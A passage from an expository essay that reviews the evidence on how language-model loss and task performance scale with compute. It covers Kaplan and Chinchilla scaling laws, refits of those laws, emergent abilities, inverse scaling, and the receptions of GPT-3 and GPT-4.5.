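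The method works only if nothing else changes. Held and colleagues used one architecture throughout and set the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters) with formulas based on the model's width and budget.

### Two recipes for the same compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins made these curves famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and compute, provided that the other factors weren't limiting the model. Each tenfold increase in efficiently allocated compute cut the loss by about 11%. The network's shape had little effect, and a model with 6 wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. On books and Wikipedia,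 which the models had not trained on, the loss was slightly higher but fell along with the loss on the training distribution.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice for most of the large models of the next two years, and they trained GPT-3 and several successors on roughly 300 billion tokens each, regardless of model size.

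Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. One of their three methods was to fit this formula to all the final losses:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

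N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the loss added by a finite model, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss is in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

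To test their conclusion, they trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. The published formula gives these figures for the two:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
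| Penalty for finite size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted error relative to Gopher's, but its additional data lowers it by nearly three times as much. In practice, Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of varied texts. Size and data may not explain the whole improvement, because Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens. With over four times as much training data, it was also more likely to have been trained on some of the test text. In a tighter comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model of the size given by their own analysis (2.8 billion parameters) outperformed one of the size given by Kaplan's recipe (4.7 billion).

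Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every model and recorded losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down, so they overstated the loss that short training runs could reach. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also cites later work that attributes the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters and tuned their smallest models.

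### What the mistake means for testing

Suppose that in 2021 a developer had trained a model ten or a hundred times larger than Gopher on the same 300 billion tokens. With Hoffmann's published constants, the floor and the data penalty alone add up to a loss of 1.94, so even an infinitely large model would not have beaten Chinchilla. The developer would have spent enormously for almost no improvement, and many people would have concluded that scaling had run out, when the problem was that the training data had not grown with the model.

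Hoffmann et al. estimate that a compute-optimal model of GPT-3's size needs 3.7 trillion training tokens, about twelve times what GPT-3 got. Comparing GPT-3 with a curve fitted to smaller models would not have revealed this shortfall, because GPT-3 landed on its curve. A match with the curve rules out a training recipe that breaks down at scale, but not one that wastes compute at every scale. Detecting that waste requires testing different recipes on the same compute budget.

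Hoffmann's formula had a fault of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered about 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They then fitted the same formula again and got:

loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The re-estimated constants fit the recovered data far better than those Hoffmann's team published. The team's error margins were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of its lead authors later explained that the software searching for the best constants had stopped too early because the code averaged the errors instead of adding them up. Rounding the constants for publication made the published fit worse.

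The main conclusion still holds. The faulty formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both Chinchilla's own design and Hoffmann's two other methods. The new fit gives about 20, which agrees with both. However, the corrected constants contradict the claim about infinitely large models, because they imply that a model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla if it were about eight times the size of Gopher, although this would be very expensive.

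### The unknown floor

At Chinchilla's scale the two fits differ by less than 2%. They part ways as they go beyond the data. The table shows the loss that each gives if a developer starts from Chinchilla and splits extra compute equally between size and data:

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Published fit | Besiroglu's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
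| 1,000 | 1.78 | 1.86 |

At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published Chinchilla fit predicts a loss slightly below the lowest that Besiroglu's fit allows at any scale. A run at that compute with a loss of 1.89 would be well above the first fit's prediction but would match the second's.

Most of the gap comes from E, which nobody has measured directly. Prediction error on text has a floor because writers make choices that no reader could foresee. If a sentence could equally well continue with "sofa" or "couch", a perfect predictor gives each a probability of one half and still has some error. Near the floor, a flattening curve may therefore mean that the model has learned nearly everything predictable in the text. The model would have succeeded at its training task, but its curve would look like that of a method that had stopped working.

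Total loss also makes progress near the floor look smaller than it is. With Besiroglu's constants, using ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the total loss by less than 3% but removes a third of the gap between Chinchilla and the floor. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that this gap is the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might greatly improve quality.

The formulas in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" set no floor on loss, though the paper acknowledges that there must be one. At large enough scales, its compute curve predicts a lower loss than its data curve allows. The two curves cross at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. The paper conjectures that the loss at the crossing, about 1.7 nats per token, is roughly the floor for natural language.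 Hoffmann's first estimate of the floor was almost the same, but the two teams used different texts and split them into tokens differently, so the agreement is only weak evidence for that figure.

A fitted floor might also reflect a limit of the method rather than of language. Kaplan and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. The LSTMs did as well on the first tokens of a passage but could not match Transformers on later ones. Anyone who had studied only LSTMs might have mistaken their limit for the limit of the text. If another method reaches a loss below the fitted floor on the same text, the floor was too high. Failing to find such a method doesn't confirm the floor, because all the methods tried so far might share a weakness.

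### Forecasts made in advance

A formula with five adjustable constants can fit past results and still be wrong about new ones, so forecasts of unfinished runs are better evidence. The clearest success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the curve loss = a × C^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the floor, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve, without any results from the run, to forecast the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The actual loss was very close to the forecast.

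OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is a fairly severe test of the claim that loss falls predictably with compute. If the curve had bent noticeably anywhere over four orders of magnitude of compute, the forecast would have missed. The main weakness is that outsiders have to rely on OpenAI for the details. OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, and it showed the forecast's accuracy only as a point on a chart. It also announced the forecast together with the result, so outsiders don't know whether other forecasts failed.

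The method has also worked outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) studies models trained on jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. It fits a curve to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and tests it on five models trained afterward. The largest prediction error was 0.66%.

Forecasts that must cover every combination of size and data are harder. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, at Meta, tested Hoffmann's formula on 134 training runs of their own and on a larger public set. It did well when size and data were in balance but went wrong when a model had far too little data for its size, or far more than usual. The formula simply adds the two penalties together, which assumes that extra data helps a large model exactly as much as a small one. The measurements showed that increasing both together helps more than that. The team therefore raised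 the sum of the penalties to a power:

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. On three runs about ten times larger than any in the team's own fitting data, Videau's version cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the public set it made much less difference to the most distant forecasts (2.5% against 2.3%). An error of 5% is serious because it is nearly twice the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute at Chinchilla's scale. The two formulas also give different best ratios of data to parameters, and at the largest budgets these differ by a factor of a hundred. Videau's version followed the measured trend better, but with so large a difference, a developer planning a very large run can't assume the best ratio is settled.

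Zhao and Ren (2026) suggest in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* that the curves bend because models learn some kinds of material faster than others. Early in the range, much of the improvement comes from the fast material, while at larger scales most of the remaining improvement comes from the slow material. A single power law therefore describes the curve only approximately, and the best split between model size and data changes as budgets grow. Small experiments cover too narrow a range to estimate several overlapping trends accurately, so slight measurement noise can cause a large forecast error. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the slope grows with distance from the fitted runs, and that having to estimate the floor adds further uncertainty. If a developer changes the data or training method while scaling up, the old curve may no longer apply.

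### When no curve appears

Researchers have sometimes trained small models and found no clean scaling law. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, show that this can happen even when a law exists. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tried different numbers of hyperparameter settings at each size, and kept the best results. With 4 settings per size, they found no law. With 64, the law was clearly visible but gave weak forecasts. It forecast the performance of larger models accurately only with 256.

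Small models were more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A poorly tuned series can therefore have too high a loss in its small models and give the wrong slope, even if its largest model is well tuned.

A stopping rule therefore matters here too, because researchers who keep tuning until they get a smooth curve are unlikely to find evidence against the claim about loss. Lourie's team partly avoided this problem by fitting the curve without larger models, which had up to 268 million parameters, and then using those models to check the fit.

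### When fresh text runs out

All of these curves are based on the assumption that data can keep growing along with compute. Hoffmann estimates that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters needs about 216 trillion tokens. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate that the stock of public human text may run out this decade.

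If the supply of text stops growing, the data penalty stops shrinking, and larger models approach a second floor above E. With 20 trillion tokens, Besiroglu's constants put this floor at about 1.85, which is 0.03 nats above E. That gap may be trivial, but it could matter a great deal if Gwern is right that the last small improvements depend on the rarest and hardest inferences. On a chart, a shortage of data would look much like the approach to E. One way to tell them apart is to add fresh text of the same kind and see whether the loss falls again.

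Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Hoffmann's main runs used less than one full pass through their data, so the formula doesn't cover repetition. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the approach to text that a model sees up to 64 times and to paraphrases of existing text. A law fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters gave forecasts for models of up to 600 million with a typical error of about 8%. These forecasts are accurate enough to show a regular pattern but too coarse to detect the gains at stake in a frontier run. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports much smaller errors for mixtures of better and worse text with repetition. Its forecasts for new mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters were off by 0.15% on average and always by less than 1%. These experiments suggest that developers can predict the effect of reusing text,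 at least at modest scales, but they don't show that reused text is as good as new text.

Synthetic text, which models write, could add to the supply. Held's team used three bodies of text, one of which mixed web pages with machine-written rephrasings, and loss fell smoothly on all three. But rephrasing mostly gives a model new wording for what people have already written. Wang and colleagues argue that with synthetic data the difficulty shifts from quantity to coverage, because there are far too many possible examples to generate and someone has to choose which are worth making. They add that in chemistry or robotics new data arrive only as fast as the experiments can run, however much compute a developer owns.

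### How far the evidence reaches

Together these experiments strongly support the loss claim over the range they cover. Different teams, using different data and architectures, keep finding that loss falls smoothly with compute when the training recipe is sound and fresh data is available. The largest experiments published with full details used around 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as Gopher and Chinchilla, and most used far less. The compute ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is more than a hundred times higher. Evidence at that scale comes mainly from the developers, including the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. The runs behind those curves differ in more than compute.

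The average loss also hides large differences between kinds of text. In one of the series that Held and colleagues trained, loss on humanities questions began 29% worse than loss on science and mathematics questions, and the gap shrank to under 5% over a hundredfold increase in compute. Among varieties of English, the gap between Canadian and American English narrowed, while the gaps for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English widened. Held and colleagues found that loss fell faster for varieties with more speakers online. This suggests that the average can fall steadily while a model gets further behind on material that is rare in its training data, which matters because general capability depends heavily on such material.

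The curves also do not show whether lower loss leads to better performance on real language tasks. Kaplan and colleagues recognised this in 2020 and called for research into the question. They compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which can look steady from year to year without showing which technologies drive it.

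## Controlled experiments on tasks

Researchers check whether lower loss makes models better at useful tasks by giving the same test to a series of models trained with increasing amounts of compute. The results looked puzzling in 2022 because loss fell smoothly across each series, while scores on many tests stayed at chance level over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose steeply.

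### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with around 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did far better. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's strong version of the scaling hypothesis is about jumps like these.

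Researchers can reasonably but wrongly blame a failed run on a model's architecture. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance with one example in its prompt on the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the problem was GPT-3's left-to-right reading of text, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which also reads only from left to right. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version used about as much compute as GPT-3, and its 540-billion-parameter version used eight times as much. Between the two, the score jumped well above chance.

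The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how the model is trained. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model scored near chance despite being larger and using more compute. They suggest better data and a different way of splitting numbers into tokens as possible reasons.

### How a score can create a jump

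Suppose a task has ten steps and a model earns the point only if it gets all ten right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% |

A smooth rise in *p* from 0.7 to 0.95 raises the score from about 3% to about 60%. Anyone who looked only at the score would think the model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

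Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the published jumps came from how answers were scored. In their mathematical model, loss per token falls as a power law, the chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), and the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is that number raised to the power L. They tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by how many edits each needed, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a steady improvement.

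Schaeffer and colleagues also wrote more test questions. A test with 100 questions can't reliably detect a success rate far below 1%, so a weak model looks like one with no ability. On the longer test, even the smallest models scored above chance. They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported there had appeared under two scoring rules. Both are all-or-nothing, since one requires the output to match the target exactly and the other requires the model to give the correct option the highest probability. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

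The *p*¹⁰ formula is only an approximation, because steps are rarely independent. If a model that gets one step right tends to get the others right too, its score is higher than the formula gives at every *p* and the jump is milder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the more practical objection that people often care about the all-or-nothing score itself. Someone who needs a working program gains little from one that is 95% correct. Researchers may also find the smooth score only after the jump has happened, too late to forecast it.

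Using a continuous score does not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models partway through training, using MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. It measured accuracy and two continuous scores: the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three began to improve only when pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained to do addition fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, when only the random seed differed, even under a continuous score. Chance may therefore determine how well a developer's single model performs, which is a serious worry when the model is too expensive to train twice.

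The dispute over emergence has since narrowed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions during a single training run, both in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

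Multiple-choice questions have no chain of steps that must all succeed, so the *p*¹⁰ argument doesn't explain why their scores are erratic. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem by following the calculation of a score from beginning to end:

1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. The negative logarithm of this probability is the loss on that answer.
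2. The evaluator discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. The evaluator takes the option with the highest probability as the model's choice and awards one point or none.

The second step causes problems because the score now also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, each gets 0.2 and the model is right. If one wrong option gets all 0.6, the model is wrong, even though its loss on the correct answer is the same.

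An invented question with four options shows how a model can improve and still lose the point:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Probability of each other wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 5.6 bits | 3.3 bits | 0.7 bits |
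| Correct answer's share among the options | 40% | 34% | 83% |
| Point awarded | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss falls at every stage, but the medium model has learned what a plausible answer looks like before learning which one is true.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step in scoring a benchmark reduces predictability, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. After the probabilities were rescaled, it exceeded 0.75 for only 40%, and converting them to right or wrong reduced the correlation further. Switching to the Brier score barely helped, because it also depends on the wrong options. Averaging over many questions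 doesn't cancel the effect either. Better forecasts would require estimating how the probability of each wrong answer to each question changes with compute. The team found some regularity in these probabilities, but also a spread of several orders of magnitude.

This complicates the evidence for a real threshold on MMLU, since a continuous score can be as hard to predict as accuracy.

### How often task scores follow a curve

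In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39%) did. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, stayed flat before improving suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

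Not all of the 61% of tasks that were irregular are counterexamples to the task claim. A task with noisy gains or a late breakthrough is hard to forecast, but models still get better at it. The count also comes from a single set of experiments. Gadre's team had itself reported that individual tasks were hard to predict and that the average over dozens of them was much more regular.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the trends depended on seemingly minor choices, such as which text was used to measure loss. To compare models with different training data, researchers must measure loss on a common text. The team compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when the common text was C4, but the C4 models appeared much better for a given loss when it was computer code. On CoQA, a test that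 asks questions in a conversation, changing the common text reversed which training collection looked better.

The trends also depended on how the tests were run. For ten tasks, the team could compare Gadre's results with those of another group. On CommonsenseQA, where the two groups had given the models different numbers of answer choices, scores changed direction in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

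Held and colleagues think that much of this disorder comes from the way researchers ask the questions. They compared three formats for MMLU:

| What the model has to score | Variation in loss explained by scale | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The letter of each option | 28% | 82.0% |
| The text of each answer, as a continuation of the question | 68% | 57.7% |
| The letter and the text together, with all the options shown | 61% | 81.3% |

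With the combined format, loss on MMLU fell smoothly with compute, and accuracy followed loss along an S-shaped curve. The team fitted the S-shaped curve to its own models, and it also held for three families of models from other developers. This is good evidence that performance on MMLU, one of the best-known examples of emergence, can be predictable. But the team picked the format partly because it gave smooth curves, so the persuasive evidence is the check on other developers' models.

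### Forecasting pass rates

Tests in which a model must write its own solution raise a different problem, since there are no listed options to distort the score but a weak model may never produce a correct answer. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI described an attempt to predict results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used this formula:

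average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

In the ten-step example, the logarithm of the whole-task score is ten times the logarithm of *p*, so a jump in the score appears as a gradual change in its logarithm.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the forecasts for four other groups were almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Like OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, this was a fairly severe but narrow test. The method only works on problems that every small model solves at least once in many tries, so it can't predict abilities that the small models show no sign of having.

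Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, followed this up with models that anyone can download. They gave 128 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark to the Pythia family, which ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and let each model try every problem many times. Their score, pass-at-*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. They fitted

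−log(pass-at-*k*) = E + A / C^α

where C is pretraining compute and E, A and α all depend on *k*. With one attempt, E was about 2 and α about 0.12. As *k* grew, E shrank to almost nothing by 100 attempts, and α rose to about 0.33 by 10,000. More attempts therefore made the benefit of compute both steeper and more regular. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries looks hopeless if it gets one attempt, but it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 10,000.

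The team also held out the result for the largest model, which had used about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted it from models that had used less compute. For 1 and 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, and the error then settled at around 10% of −log(pass-at-*k*). For 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. A formula based on model size and data did about as well. So did a second formula, based on the probability that a model assigned to a written-out reference solution. The second formula's fitted constants stayed stable even when the fit used models with 100,000 times less compute than the target.

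These results come from one benchmark and one family of models, and extending them would be risky. With natural logarithms, the fitted value E = 2 implies that no amount of compute could raise the one-attempt pass rate above e^(−2), or about 14%, yet GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training and prompted it to reason step by step. Still, the ceiling clearly came from the Pythia recipe or the fit rather than from the task.

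### Tasks on which larger models did worse

If lower loss always helped, no task would get harder for a model as it grew. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, offered prizes for counterexamples. They received 99 submissions and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP of training. Eleven won a prize. These were mostly simple tasks, and people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. The organisers proposed four causes:

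| Cause | Example of a winning task |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | Finish a famous quotation with a different ending, as instructed |
| The model imitates bad patterns in its training data | Draw a valid inference that people often get wrong |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Answer "A beagle is not a type of ___?" without overlooking the "not" |
| Correct examples in the prompt suggest a wrong rule | Judge whether a bet was wise when the earlier examples all had fitting outcomes |

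On questions containing a negation, small models guessed at random. Many models trained with more than about 10²² FLOP did worse than random, because they had learned to recognise that a beagle is a dog but still missed the negation.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Scores fell steadily with scale on only four tasks. Six tasks were U-shaped, meaning that scores fell and then recovered, and one improved throughout. They suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor an easier task that resembles it, medium models do the easier task, and large models can ignore the easier task and do the real one. When they put one worked example in the prompt, the four remaining tasks became U-shaped or flat.

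The recovery was often incomplete. On several of the U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, and on some it was near chance. GPT-4 later improved further, doing well on the betting task and almost perfectly on the inference task, but it still corrected spelling mistakes that the prompt had told it to copy. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as it did on a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input.

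More recently, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. The study selected these problems because they showed this pattern, so the large average effect among them is unsurprising. Asking for short answers reversed the order, which suggests that the larger models could solve the problems but lost points because of how they answered.

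Using more compute to answer a question can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning caused models little trouble on the old Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, but they built new tasks on which it did. In one, the model has to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but irrelevant mathematics surrounds the question. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, and with five distractions DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30%. Anyone who counts answer-time compute as scaling has to allow for such cases, although reasoning less would avoid many of them.

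### How to read a flat score or a jump

A flat score is weak evidence that scaling has stopped working. Suppose a model with a success rate of 0.5 per step scores zero on 100 questions of the ten-step task, and a larger model also scores zero. If the larger model had made no progress, the chance of that score was 91%. If its success rate per step had risen to 0.6, the chance was still 55%. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower their belief in progress only from 50% to 38%. A test with 10,000 questions would distinguish these cases, since the larger model would get about 10 right without progress and about 60 with it. The probabilities the model assigns to the correct answers would also distinguish them. Wei, Tay and colleagues found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss calculated from these probabilities was already improving while scores were still near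 chance.

A jump can mislead in the opposite direction, by exaggerating how much the model has changed. When the success rate per step rises from 0.7 to 0.95, the score on a ten-step task becomes about 21 times higher. That is a real gain for a user with a ten-step job, but an observer might conclude that the model has mastered tasks of that kind. On a task with a hundred such steps, the same model would succeed 0.6% of the time, and it would need a success rate per step of about 0.999 to reach 90%.

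There is good evidence that performance on most tasks improves as loss falls. Not every task improves, but the exceptions often shrink or disappear in larger models or with better prompts. The best evidence is that the probability of the correct answer rises with compute on most questions, averages over many tasks follow fairly regular trends, and OpenAI's coding forecasts, made before anyone knew the result, were accurate. To predict a particular ability at a particular scale, a developer needs evidence from that task, preferably from models within about two orders of magnitude of the planned run's compute.

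Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with short answers that are easy to check. Wei, Tay and colleagues warned that models might never improve much on tasks far outside even a very large training set, and the sufficiency claim is true only if models improve on those tasks too.

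## Single very large training runs

Controlled experiments with the largest models are too expensive. A developer trains one model, usually changes the data, code and post-training at the same time, and compares the result with its own previous model or a rival's. Outsiders often have to guess how much compute the developer used. These runs are still worth studying because they reach scales that no controlled series has reached.

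### GPT-3's two receptions

OpenAI posted its GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. Two years later, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many researchers had thought it absurd to spend so much on moderate gains in benchmark scores, and that the consensus was that the paper was disappointing. Six months after the paper appeared, people had spent months marvelling at the model's text, the paper had won a Best Paper award, and researchers were explaining that the result had been obvious. By 2022 the complaint was that larger models were of course better and that building them was mere engineering.

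People who had been disappointed by GPT-3 changed their minds in 2020, after many more users had tried the model and found better ways to prompt it. This cast doubt on the assumption that early prompts had shown what the model could do. OpenAI had also wasted compute by training the model on too little text for its size. Both problems made the return on scale look smaller than it was.

Gwern supported the scaling hypothesis early and may remember the scoffing as more general than it was. But the episode shows that a model's reception is a poor measure of its scale. In 2022 Gwern predicted that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. Gwern later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT was a somewhat improved version of an existing model with a more convenient web page, but it became so popular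 that the companies changed course. Anyone who judged progress by public excitement would have seen a huge jump in late 2022, though little of it came from a larger training run.

GPT-3 passed one test that existed beforehand, because its loss fell on the trend line from smaller models. But no one had recorded predictions of its benchmark scores, so critics could call the gains moderate while supporters called them a turning point.

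### GPT-4.5: a wall or a point on the trend

In February 2025, OpenAI released its next very large model, developed under the name Orion, as GPT-4.5. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a commentary from the time of release, estimates that the model had five times as many parameters as GPT-4 and twice as much training data, and so took about ten times the compute. These figures are guesses with wide margins of error. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's compute, that implies about 10²⁶ FLOP.

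Expectations had fallen before the release. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cited a report by The Information that Orion was better than earlier models but improved on them far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. In January, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that growing evidence suggested pretraining might be hitting a wall, and warned that governments were writing laws that assumed it was not.

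The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of scaling, declared the matter settled before the model was available. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Orion would be called GPT-4.5, Marcus inferred from the name, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, that OpenAI could get no further with the model and did not dare to call it GPT-5. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the project was late and extremely expensive, and concluded that Orion had probably never met the expectations implied by scaling laws.

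Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the opposite account in The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. Chen said that OpenAI uses all its earlier models to project how well the next one should perform, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection for ten times the compute. It was numbered 4.5 because a tenfold increase was half a step in the series. OpenAI said the improvement on traditional benchmarks was similar to the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

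Chen's argument about the number is a good response to much of the disappointment. According to Transformer, each earlier numbered GPT model was roughly 100 times larger than the one before. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase should give about half the improvement of a hundredfold one, so the trend implies a smaller gain than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The name is also poor evidence for Marcus's reading, because OpenAI would have had reason to choose it whether the run had failed or gone as planned.

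But OpenAI had not published its projections before the release, so outsiders had only Chen's word that the model matched them. The loss figures OpenAI disclosed in November 2026 give Chen some support because they show that GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than GPT-4o, but they do not show how much better OpenAI had projected it would be.

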